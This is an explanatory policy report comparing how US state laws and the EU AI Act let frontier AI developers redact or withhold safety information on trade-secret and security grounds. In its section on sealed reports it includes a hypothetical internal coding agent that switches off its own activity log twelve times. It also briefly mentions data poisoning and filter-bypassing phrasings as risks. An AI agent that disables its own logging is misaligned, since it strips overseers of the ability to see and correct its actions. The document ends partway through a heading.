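# What trade-secret and confidentiality exemptions remove from frontier AI safety disclosure

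## Trade secrets, disclosure duties and the ways a fact can go missing

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI train and offer to the public and other businesses. Since 2025 several governments have required these companies to disclose how they test their models for severe dangers, such as help with making biological weapons, and what they do about the dangers they find. Nearly all the new laws contain a confidentiality exemption, which lets a company leave information out of a disclosure or keeps the information from the public after an authority has received it. Trade secrets are among the broadest of the interests these exemptions protect.

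In the United States, California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents and report certain incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in January 2027. The state laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and they place their heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", which have over $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act requires detailed technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and much less for the public. Some governments also keep algorithm registers, which are official lists that describe each algorithm in use under set fields. Developers have also written frontier AI frameworks, their own protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, some before any law required them.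 These voluntary documents leave room for secrecy too. In its framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Google DeepMind says it aims to inform governments about dangerous models, subject to "considerations around proprietary and sensitive information".

### What counts as a trade secret

The federal definition, in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021), covers business, scientific and technical information in any form that meets certain conditions. *Trade Secret—Defined*, a jury instruction from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, splits this definition into three elements: the information is in fact secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has actual or potential economic value because it is secret. California's statute is largely identical to the *Uniform Trade Secrets Act* (1985),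 a model law for the states by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Trade Secrets Law in California*. The model law's definition differs little from the federal one.

Whether information counts as secret depends on what competitors know, not on what the public knows. Until 2016 the federal definition referred to information not generally known to "the public"; Congress then changed this to people who could profit from the information. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws gives the example of a metal-casting method that is unknown to the general public but well known in the foundry industry, and so is not a trade secret. By the same reasoning, a safety test that all the large AI developers already use is not a trade secret, even if outsiders know little about it. The owner of a trade secret also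 has no monopoly on it. A competitor may lawfully discover it through its own research or by reverse engineering (working backward from the finished product), and two companies that find the same thing independently can each hold it as a secret.

The measures that protect a trade secret need not be extreme. The commissioners list telling employees that a secret exists, limiting access to people who need it and controlling entry to a plant. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, describes modern equivalents in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing challenging AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to publish high-level facts about their training data. They include confidentiality terms for all staff, storage locations that few employees know, access rights that expire when a project ends, and simulated break-ins. A company loses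 a secret by publishing it, but can share it in a controlled way, for instance with licensees, and still own it. The same would seem to apply to sharing it with an inspector who has promised silence.

The requirement of value excludes less than one might expect. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine its answers, are the clearest example because anyone who copied them could run the model without paying to train it. The mixture of training data may also qualify. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning them, arguing that rivals would immediately try to acquire whatever they lacked. Hattingh (2025), in *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, adds system prompts (a company's standing instructions to its model), computing resources and testing procedures. Hattingh gives the hypothetical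 example of an efficient new safety test that a competitor could rebuild from its basic premise alone. Under the state bills then in draft, a developer could have withheld the entire procedure and still complied fully.

Failed experiments can also qualify as trade secrets. The commissioners meant their definition to include long and expensive research which proves that a process does not work, because a rival who learned the result would save the expense. On Hattingh's reading, even the fact that a developer has reached a certain capability could be a trade secret, if the company guards that fact and would lose a competitive edge if it were released. This is awkward for safety law, because disclosure duties are meant to reveal when a model gains a dangerous ability.

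A company must still prove its trade-secret claim if someone contests it. xAI failed to do so in March 2026, and a federal judge declined to suspend AB 2013 while the company's lawsuit continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the judge accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. In the order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), the judge criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling was preliminary, so xAI can still bring better evidence.

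Some information that companies would rather keep quiet also fits the definition of a trade secret poorly. A poor test result may embarrass a developer, but embarrassment is not part of the definition, and a rival often cannot build anything with the result. Hattingh is concerned that courts usually settle such questions only when somebody litigates them. Until then, a company has a strong incentive to treat information as a trade secret even when its status is doubtful.

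### Other kinds of confidential information

Trade secrets are one kind of confidential business information, which is commercial information that a firm gives an authority on the understanding that the authority will not publish it. Such information need not pass the three-part test for trade secrets. For example, the fee that a developer pays an outside testing firm can qualify even though it may be of little use to a rival. Freedom-of-information rules support these understandings at least where trade secrets are at stake. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) notes that the rules allow agencies to withhold information whose release may interfere with trade secrecy.

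Developers withhold security-sensitive information because a reader could use it to do harm. A published list of phrasings that get past a model's filter on weapons questions would be just as dangerous if the developer were a charity with no competitors. SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) accordingly allows redactions to protect cybersecurity, public safety and national security, as well as trade secrets. Not all safety work is this sensitive. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can generally describe its alignment practices without revealing a specific weakness, but details of its monitors and classifiers (programs that sort acceptable from unacceptable content)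 may show an attacker their weak points.

A government official, rather than the company, decides that information is classified because its release would damage national security, and the company then cannot publish it even if it wants to. If a national laboratory used secret weapons data to test what a model knows about nuclear design, the detailed results could be classified. One safety document may contain information of every kind, and the reasons for withholding each part can lapse at different times. A trade-secret claim weakens once competitors have caught up, but a list of working attacks on a filter does not become safer to publish.

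### Why AI companies rely on secrecy

AI developers depend on trade secrecy largely because patents and copyright suit their work poorly. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, explains that copyright requires a human author, while a model's weights come out of a mathematical training process. A patent requires an invention specific enough to define in an application, and a new algorithm or model architecture may count only as an abstract idea. Much of the progress in AI has come instead from better data selection, larger spending on computing, management and technical know-how, all of which a company can protect as secrets but hardly any of which it could patent. Patents also carry a risk that the commissioners pointed out in 1985. An inventor must publish the invention in exchange for a temporary monopoly, and if a court later finds the patent invalid,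 the inventor loses the monopoly while competitors keep the information.

*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* sets out the economic case for secrecy, which is based on free-riding. If competitors can copy expensive research, the company that paid for it loses market share and has less reason to invest in more. The argument is strongest for facts that a rival could use at once, such as an unusual source of good data. It is weaker for a model's score on a safety test, unless the score also reveals how the company achieved it.

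The risk of attack gives developers other reasons to withhold information. Musser describes three techniques that leave AI developers unusually exposed. In distillation, someone trains a cheaper model on an existing model's answers until it behaves in much the same way. Membership inference uses carefully chosen questions to find out whether a particular item was in a model's training data. Both work through access to the model itself, so redacting a safety document does little against either. Data poisoning is a stronger reason for withholding information, because an attacker who knows how a developer gathers its data can plant a small number of doctored items online and cause the model trained on them to misbehave. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 indicators of openness, records that Google acknowledged a lack of public disclosure on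 30 of them. The company cited poisoning as a risk of disclosing its training data, and trade secrets and reverse engineering as reasons not to disclose computing use and architecture.

Disclosure can also change how developers behave. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one company reveals a large shift of computing power toward internal AI research, competitors may feel compelled to follow. They also discuss a concern raised by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that pressure to publish unfavourable findings could discourage developers from looking for them.

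These harms are real, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) accepts that companies sometimes need to limit disclosure to protect trade secrets, but notes that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers and policymakers to study the models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls the tension between openness and protection from misuse the "transparency-security trade-off". Most of the harms, however, come from publication. A state official who learns where a developer gets its data is not a competitor and has no wish to poison the data.

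### Who could read a safety fact

The public is the largest audience and the hardest to control. It includes researchers and journalists who can compare developers, but also every competitor and attacker. A regulator, such as California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office, can read the same material under a duty of confidence and may be able to act on it. An outside auditor reads it by agreement with the developer or because a law requires an audit, and may have technical skill that a regulator lacks. Charnock and colleagues recount, for example, that Anthropic shared internal materials and answered written and spoken questions for METR's review of a report on sabotage risk. Finally, a business customer, such as a hospital that builds a model into its records system, needs to know about failures that could affect its own product, and learns what its contract or the law entitles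 it to know.

Charnock and colleagues propose giving high-level summaries to the public and sensitive detail to regulators and trusted third parties. They concede that outside readers have difficulty confirming a report's accuracy without access to the models and the infrastructure around them. A regulator or third party who receives the sensitive detail may therefore know more than the public and still be unable to check what the company chose to report.

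### Four ways a fact goes missing

Sometimes a fact goes missing because the law doesn't require anyone to report it. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", but under the definition in AGORA's text, the theft of model weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an intruder copies a frontier model's weights and no one gets hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to California under that law unless it meets some other part of the definition. The developer then has no need to claim an exemption, and the regulator may know as little as the public.

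A law may also require only a summary. A model might complete a planning exercise for making a toxin in 4 percent of ordinary attempts, but in 30 percent after specialists have spent a week refining their instructions. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must include summaries of its risk assessments and their results in its transparency report, which it publishes when it deploys a new frontier model. A system card, the developer's usual account of a model's tests, risks and safeguards, can serve as that report. The company might write that the model stayed below the company's threshold for catastrophic risk. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements, but a short summary can be fair and still omit the 30 percent figure, and readers would have no sign that it was missing. Abolishing every trade-secret exemption would not reveal this figure or the stolen weights.

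Redaction, the removal of a passage from a document before another reader receives it, at least lets readers see that something is missing. For example, a company might publish a framework saying that an automated monitor reads one in fifty of its internal AI agents' sessions, but black out the figure. SB 53 allows redactions that are necessary to protect trade secrets or security. The developer must describe the character of what it removed and justify the removal, as far as the reasons for secrecy permit, and must keep the full text for five years. States differ on who may see that text. In the monitoring example, the public could tell that a figure exists, but not whether the monitor reads half of all sessions or one in a thousand. Nor could it easily tell whether the company was hiding the figure from rivals, attackers or critics.

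A fact can also be sealed, meaning that it reaches the regulator but not the public. Suppose an internal coding agent switches off its own activity log twelve times in three months, and the developer reports this to the Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers must regularly send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The office must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and AGORA's text of the law exempts them from the California Public Records Act. A journalist who requests the file will not get it, and a business customer whose software the agent helped to write has no right to it under SB 53. Sealing is a smaller loss than the other ways a fact can go missing if somebody in the office has the time and skill to act on the fact. But a sealed report can also be incomplete. The office is entitled only to a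 summary, so the developer could write of "occasional logging failures" and leave out both the number and the agent's part in them.

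## US state laws: who may redact and who sees the full text

California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical redaction clauses. In each state, the developer decides what to redact, within a list of permitted grounds, and must keep the redacted material for five years. Illinois will let a private auditor read the full text from 2028, while California and New York give no outsider an express right to see it.

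### California's redaction clause, step by step

The clause is section 22757.12(f) of the state's Business and Professions Code, which the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) added. It applies when a frontier developer "publishes documents to comply with this section". The section requires two main documents. A large frontier developer must publish its frontier AI framework and, within 30 days of any material change, the new version and a justification. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A smaller developer's report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, few of which are worth hiding. The clause matters mostly for large developers, whose reports must also summarise their risk assessments.

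Section 22757.12(f) doesn't cover documents that developers send to the state in confidence, such as incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use, so it doesn't permit developers to redact them. They would rarely need to, because the state asks only for a short statement or a summary.

SB 53 lets a developer redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another federal or state law. The law doesn't define a trade secret, so California's general definition presumably applies. Confidential business information that isn't a trade secret is not on the list. The word "necessary" also implies that a developer shouldn't remove a whole page if blacking out one number protects the secret. But no official has to approve a redaction beforehand or review it afterwards.

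The developer must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version. For example, it might write that it removed two paragraphs about a testing procedure because competitors could copy it. The law sets no format, and it is unclear whether each redaction needs its own note or whether one general statement at the front is enough. A developer may write less where the explanation would itself reveal the secret, and it also decides when that is the case. Substantiation is a stronger requirement, under which a company must give an authority reasons and evidence for a claim of secrecy. Here, the developer gives its explanation to the document's readers, without supporting evidence.

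The clause specifies no starting date for the five-year retention period, though the natural reading is the date of the redaction. On that reading, a company that offers a model for six years could lawfully destroy the record while customers are still using the model. The clause also does not identify anyone who may ask to see the retained text.

SB 53 may also let a developer omit information without marking the omission, because the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal government entity. If a contract for classified testing forbade any mention of a result, the developer could argue that it did not have to publish the result or note that it had been left out.

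### Can California's Attorney General obtain the full text?

SB 53 gives state officials no express right to the unredacted documents. The Office of Emergency Services can read a company's framework on the company's website, like anyone else. If a large frontier developer fails to publish a compliant document, only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A document with unnecessary redactions would presumably not comply. Smaller frontier developers can also use the redaction clause but don't face these penalties.

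Once the Attorney General has filed a lawsuit, the state can use discovery to demand relevant records from the company, and a judge can restrict who reads them. The Attorney General can probably get the full text before suing. SB 53 leaves rights and remedies under existing law intact, and California's Government Code lets the heads of state departments subpoena records when investigating possible violations of laws under their department's jurisdiction. The Attorney General has this power as head of the state's Department of Justice. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the Attorney General can seek a court order.

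These general powers fill only part of the gap. They work best when the Attorney General already suspects a violation, but a redaction may hide the passage that would raise suspicion. An employee might tip off the state, since SB 53 protects some staff who report violations, but otherwise the state has little to go on except the company's own explanation. The powers also don't provide for specialists to routinely read the full frameworks and compare them across developers. The five-year retention rule still helps because the record should exist if an investigator asks for it.

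### New York's lost right of access

New York's legislature initially gave the state much more access. The 2025 version of the RAISE Act, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*, required large developers to write a safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. They had to publish the protocol "with appropriate redactions" and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's homeland security division. On request, these offices could see the protocol "with redactions only to the extent required by federal law", so a company could not have withheld a passage from them merely because it contained a trade secret.

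The 2025 version also required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, and to keep these records for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. State officials had a right to see the testing protocol but not these records, so they could have read how a company planned to test its models but might have needed an investigation to get the scores.

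New York's amended law no longer expressly entitles officials to read what a developer has removed. Governor Kathy Hochul had complained of a lack of "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She agreed changes with the legislature and signed them on March 27, 2026. The New York State Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaces the entire 2025 article. The new redaction clause, in section 1421 of the code as reproduced in the legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026), has the same five grounds, duty to explain and five-year retention period as California's.

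The amendment also weakened the law on omissions. The 2025 version prohibited developers from knowingly making materially misleading "statements or omissions" in their safety documents. The new article prohibits materially false or misleading statements but no longer mentions omissions. It still prohibits omissions that make a statement misleading, but the change removes the most direct argument against a selective redaction.

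New York now requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each required topic, whereas California's SB 53 requires only a description of how the developer approaches it. A company that wants to keep a testing method out of its New York framework has less room to write vaguely, so it has more reason to make a visible redaction, which it must then explain. This difference doesn't extend to transparency reports, for which both states accept summaries of the risk assessments and their results.

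### What New York's new office could require

The new article creates an office within New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. The department calls it the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, 2026, and will oversee incident reporting.

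DIGIT might be able to restore some of the lost access by regulation. Section 1429, published as the New York State Legislature's *Rulemaking authority* (2026), lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would facilitate safety and transparency, such as "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office". The section does not specify whether DIGIT could demand the full text or only the redacted version. However, the redaction clause covers documents that developers publish to comply with section 1421. A framework sent privately to DIGIT under a new regulation would not be such a document, so the developer might not be able to rely on the clause to redact it.

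A developer could reasonably reply that the legislature considered an express right of access in 2026 and removed it, which suggests that it did not expect an agency to restore it. Confidentiality is another difficulty, because the new article exempts incident reports and assessments of internal use from New York's public-records law but has no similar exemption for full frameworks. DIGIT would have to rely on the general protection for trade secrets to keep them from competitors. A careful regulation might solve both problems, but section 1429 doesn't require DIGIT to write one.

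DIGIT also decides what information large developers must provide when they register. For registration, the article lists only names, addresses, owners and contacts, so demanding secret test methods at that stage would require a very broad reading of the provision.

On November 17, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce AI safety laws. She can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, the law leaves existing remedies in place, so investigators might obtain the full text. A further bill, Senator Gounardes's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), would add an outside verifier explicitly tasked with checking redactions.

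### The Illinois audit

Illinois has already enacted an audit requirement in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538). The Act takes effect in January 2027, and its redaction clause, section 10(g), matches California's. The duties to publish a framework and commission an audit begin in January 2028. During 2027, a developer can therefore redact its transparency reports without an auditor reading the full versions.

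From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with section 10. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. Because section 10 contains the redaction clause as well as the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, the auditor can examine whether a redaction was necessary and whether the developer explained it properly. The Act doesn't list this as a separate task, though, and an auditor with limited time might concentrate on whether the developer followed its framework.

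The Act partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that hopes for next year's contract may be reluctant to challenge a doubtful secrecy claim, even though its current fee does not depend on the result.

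Developers may require the auditor to review the material on the developer's premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and demand confidentiality. Here the Act protects "trade secrets and confidential business information", a wider class than the trade secrets that justify redactions in public documents. These conditions address much of the objection that wider access would spread secrets, but they could also make the audit harder. Someone comparing hundreds of pages of test logs needs notes, and a second auditor could not easily check a conclusion if the first could not keep copies of the evidence.

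The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain the audit's method and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

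State officials do not have a right to the unredacted report. Under section 10(d)(4), the developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report. It must send the redacted version to the Attorney General and to the state agency in charge, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Both offices may also request access to the report, but again "with redactions" that section 10(g) permits.

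The right to request access may still let the state see more than the public does. The published version may contain "appropriate redactions", a phrase the Act does not define. If a company redacted material merely because it was embarrassing, the state could request a version with only the redactions that section 10(g) allows, though trade secrets would be hidden in both versions.

Section 15(f) exempts from the Illinois Freedom of Information Act any unredacted audit report "in the possession of the Agency or the Attorney General", and any of the auditor's working papers that reach them. This protects the full report if the state holds it, perhaps because the company volunteered it or investigators obtained it, but does not require the company to hand it over.

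An earlier draft of New York's RAISE Act, S6953-A, had a different version of the clause. It required a similar annual audit, and likewise gave the auditor unredacted materials and the public a redacted report. But state officials could request the audit report with only the redactions that federal law required. The version that passed in 2025 did not include the audit, and the March 2026 amendment did not restore it.

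The Illinois audit can give the state a reason to investigate that California's Attorney General may lack. A company could redact the technical details of a deviation from its own rules if they revealed a trade secret, but the fact that it deviated would seldom qualify as a trade secret. An Attorney General who reads that the auditor found a deviation has grounds to ask for more information. This depends on the auditor including the deviation in the report, because section 10 doesn't require the auditor to alert the state directly.

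### One redacted test under all three laws

Suppose a large frontier developer invents a cheap, automated test of whether a model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. Its new model scores 62 out of 100, and its framework requires stronger safeguards at 70. In the transparency report, the company writes that it used a new biological test and that the model scored below the threshold. It redacts the method as a trade secret and the score on grounds of public safety. The company could have avoided redacting the score by writing a vaguer summary, but it chooses to let readers see that information is missing.

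The company can plausibly claim that the method should stay secret, because a competitor could copy it and some of the questions might help an attacker. Its case for withholding the score is weaker. It has already disclosed that the model falls below the threshold, and the exact figure adds little to that, even if the company argues that a high score would advertise the model to malicious users.

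In California, the public, competitors and business customers learn that the test exists, that the company considers the result acceptable, and roughly why it withheld the rest. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General learn the same, unless the company includes more in a confidential submission or the Attorney General investigates. Only the company is certain to have the method and the score, which it must retain for five years.

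The result in New York is the same for now. DIGIT and the Attorney General see the published report. A regulation requiring full frameworks might reveal the method, but not necessarily the score, which belongs in the transparency report. Under the repealed 2025 text, officials could have asked for the protocol and read any description of the method in it, but they would not have had the same express right to the record containing the score.

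From 2028, an auditor in Illinois can read the redacted method and score, perhaps in a room at the company's offices and without taking a copy. The auditor can check that 62 is below 70 and consider whether the score needed to be secret. If the auditor's report mentions the method or the score, the company may redact them again, provided that the redaction is necessary on one of the permitted grounds. The state and the public would then see the auditor's conclusion on compliance but not the method or the score.

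The difference matters more if the company has lied. If the model actually scored 74, the claim that it stayed below the threshold would be a materially false statement in all three states. In California and New York, no outsider has routine access to the score that would show the claim was false. An Illinois auditor would see the discrepancy if the unredacted report gave the true score. If the company had falsified that report too, the auditor would need the original test records, which the Act makes available when they are reasonably necessary for the audit.

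The auditor's task is still narrower than judging whether the model is safe. A poor test might produce a score of 62 for a model that could give a novice serious help. The company could have followed its framework and passed the audit, while biologists who might have spotted the flaw never saw the method. But the audit can also benefit people outside Illinois. A developer will probably publish the same transparency report for every state, and Californians and New Yorkers can read the published audit findings.

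### The three laws compared

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: Public Act 104-0538 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| **Documents open to redaction** | Published frameworks and transparency reports | Published frameworks and transparency reports | Published frameworks, transparency reports and audit reports |
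| **Grounds for redacting frameworks and transparency reports** | Trade secrets, developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | Same as California | Same as California |
| **Retention of removed material** | Five years | Five years | Five years; full audit report for the period of deployment plus five years |
| **Outsider with a right to the full text** | None | None | Annual auditor, from 2028 |
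| **What state officials receive or can read routinely** | Published version | Published version | Published version and redacted audit report |
| **Possible route to the full text for the state** | Investigation or lawsuit by the Attorney General | Investigation or lawsuit by the Attorney General; possibly a DIGIT regulation | Investigation or lawsuit by the Attorney General |
| **Maximum penalty for a large developer's non-compliant document** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
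| **Who can read the redacted test method and score** | Developer only | Developer only | Developer and, from 2028, its auditor |

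## The EU AI Act: full documentation for the regulator, little for the public

The EU's AI Act entitles the AI Office to detailed documentation of nearly every general-purpose model on the European market, and gives developers no right to remove trade secrets first. A developer may therefore have to give the office the full version of a test method that it redacts in California. Businesses that build products on a model receive less documentation, and developers can leave trade secrets out of it. The Act doesn't require developers to publish any safety results, although most large developers have promised to publish summaries under a voluntary code.

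### The documentation for a general-purpose model

The European Union's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* requires developers to document different things for different readers. Under Article 53(1)(a), a developer must write technical documentation on the model's training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. The documentation stays with the developer until the AI Office or a national authority asks for it.

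The European Union's *Annex XI* (2024) lists the minimum contents of the documentation. All developers must describe the model's intended tasks, architecture and number of parameters, and how they obtained and selected the training data. They must also report the computing resources, training time and energy the model required. Developers closely guard several of these facts, as Google does with its models' architecture and computing use.

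Annex XI requires more from developers of models with "systemic risk", which are general-purpose models that rival the most advanced ones and could cause large-scale harm. These developers must also describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail. Article 53(1)(a) contains no exception for trade secrets. Article 53(7) requires authorities to treat whatever they obtain, "including trade secrets", under the Act's confidentiality rules. That wording only makes sense if developers have to hand over trade secrets.

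Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer to give businesses that integrate the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. This duty is "without prejudice to" the need to protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. If the model often miscalculates children's doses, a company using it to build an assistant for hospitals should be told, but it has no clear right to the training method that caused the problem.

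Annex XII of the EU AI Act sets the minimum for this package. That minimum includes the model's architecture, the technical means of integrating it, and the type and provenance of its training data, but not its computing use or evaluation results. It is unclear whether a developer can leave out a required item that is itself a trade secret. The developer could argue that the secrecy clause allows this, while a customer could reply that the minimum always applies and the clause limits only the detail. The customer can complain to the AI Office.

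Developers of free, open-source models with public weights do not have to provide either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk. The only public document Article 53 requires is a summary of the content used for training. The Act's public database covers high-risk AI systems, such as some recruitment tools, rather than general-purpose models.

### Whom Article 78 binds and what it protects

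*Article 78*, the Act's main confidentiality rule, requires everyone involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. This includes the Commission and its AI Office, the national authorities that supervise AI products, and the notified bodies that certify some of those products. The Article specifically protects trade secrets, confidential business information and source code, as well as investigations, legal proceedings, security interests and classified information.

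The protection for commercial information doesn't apply in the cases listed in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. Article 78 also preserves the authorities' powers to exchange information and issue warnings. If the AI Office discovered that a model was giving users workable instructions for a toxin, confidentiality shouldn't stop it from alerting national authorities. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

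Article 78 has applied since 2 August 2025. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists it among the provisions that started early, together with the chapter on general-purpose models. Some online copies of the Act instead give 2 August 2026, when most of the Act began to apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other dates in Article 113 in July 2026 but did not change this one. The power to fine developers of general-purpose models did not start until August 2026, so for a year the AI Office had to protect the information developers gave it but could not fine them for giving too little.

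### Does Article 78 obstruct the regulator?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that Article 78 lets companies hide information from regulators. According to Gauci, a company can often delay or block access merely by claiming that information is confidential, and the authority must then go to court to see it. Gauci adds that providers might redact their documentation or refuse to disclose it. The paper was published in July 2025, before Article 78 applied, so it describes a risk in the Act's text rather than experience with the Act.

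Article 78 doesn't support most of this charge. Gauci treats "strictly necessary" as a test for disclosure, but in the Article it limits what authorities may request. Gauci also quotes a line saying that confidentiality "must not prevent or hinder effective enforcement", which doesn't appear in the Article. More importantly, the Article's duties fall on the authorities and the people who work with them. It gives a developer no right to refuse a request or black out a passage.

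Margoni and King (2026) read the Act very differently in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*. They describe Article 53 as a set of tiers in which more sensitive information goes to a narrower audience. The regulator is in the narrowest tier and receives information through a confidential channel protected by Article 78. On this reading, the confidentiality rules restrict what the AI Office may pass on, not what it may see.

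Margoni and King also argue that an authority, rather than the company, should decide whether a secrecy claim is justified. They rely on *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a February 2025 case about a credit-scoring company that cited trade secrets when asked to explain an automated assessment. The EU's Court of Justice rejected blanket secrecy claims and required an authority or court to weigh the interests in each case. The case concerned a person's rights under data-protection law, so it applies to the AI Act only by analogy. Gauci relies on the same judgment and disagrees with Margoni and King largely about whether the Act already works this way or needs an amendment to do so.

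Margoni and King have the better reading of the text, but Gauci identifies a weakness. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", so a developer could contest a request by arguing, for instance, that the AI Office can assess the developer's security without a copy of its source code. Authorities must also delete data once they no longer need it, which could make it harder to compare a developer's current claims with those it made three years earlier. These limits could narrow or slow the AI Office's access, but they don't allow a developer to refuse access because the information is a trade secret.

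### What signatories of the Code of Practice must send

Independent experts drafted the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice at the Commission's request. Developers that sign it agree to report regularly instead of only providing documentation on request. They can use the Code to show compliance with the Act, though signing isn't conclusive proof. The chapter on models with systemic risk, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), requires signatories to send the AI Office two main documents.

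The first is the company's safety framework, which resembles the frontier AI frameworks that the US state laws require. The company must give the AI Office access to an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it internally. The second is a "Model Report", which is due by the time the model goes on the market. The company may redact it only where national security laws require this. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the report up to 15 business days late, but it must immediately send an interim version that justifies the launch.

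A Model Report contains much of what the state laws let developers summarise or redact. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, and explain the tasks, the scoring and the methods used to draw out the model's full abilities. The developer must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and provide more if the AI Office asks. An official can use these samples to see whether a model that failed a test lacked the knowledge or refused to answer.

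The report must also explain in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable, and specify the conditions under which that justification would fail. It covers the company's security measures and, at a high level, the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months, which would interest competitors. A signatory must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models.

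Some information can still be missing from the AI Office's copy. The national security exception covers any national security laws "to which Signatories are subject", which would include American ones, so US law could keep classified test results from the AI Office as well as from the public. Developers must include outside evaluators' reports only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract between a developer and its evaluator might keep the evaluator's report out of the file, although the developer would still have to report the relevant results itself. Small and medium-sized companies may also provide less detail.

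The AI Office can ask for further material, including a detailed description of the model's architecture and of every evaluation conducted under the chapter. Signatories must keep this documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. California requires developers to keep the text they redact for only five years.

A separate chapter, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, covers the ordinary documentation under Article 53. Signatories promise to provide the relevant parts to businesses that build on the model, and to the AI Office on request. National authorities must request the documentation through the AI Office, and can do so only when they strictly need it for their supervisory tasks.

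### What the public receives under the Code

Signatories must publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, but only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". The summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories can leave out "sensitive commercial information" and anything whose publication would make their safeguards less effective. They need not publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been fully assessed.

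This gives readers less than California's redaction clause does. The phrase "sensitive commercial information" appears to cover more than trade secrets, and could include the date of a future launch. The Code also doesn't require a developer to mark where it has removed something or explain why, so a European reader may not be able to tell a complete summary from one that omits the most worrying result.

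The AI Office, however, can compare the published summary with the full report, while California's officials have no routine way to do so. If a developer told the public that a model was harmless but told the AI Office that the model had come close to a dangerous threshold, the Office would have evidence of the discrepancy. The Code doesn't require the Office to make this comparison or publish what it finds.

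### Who did not sign

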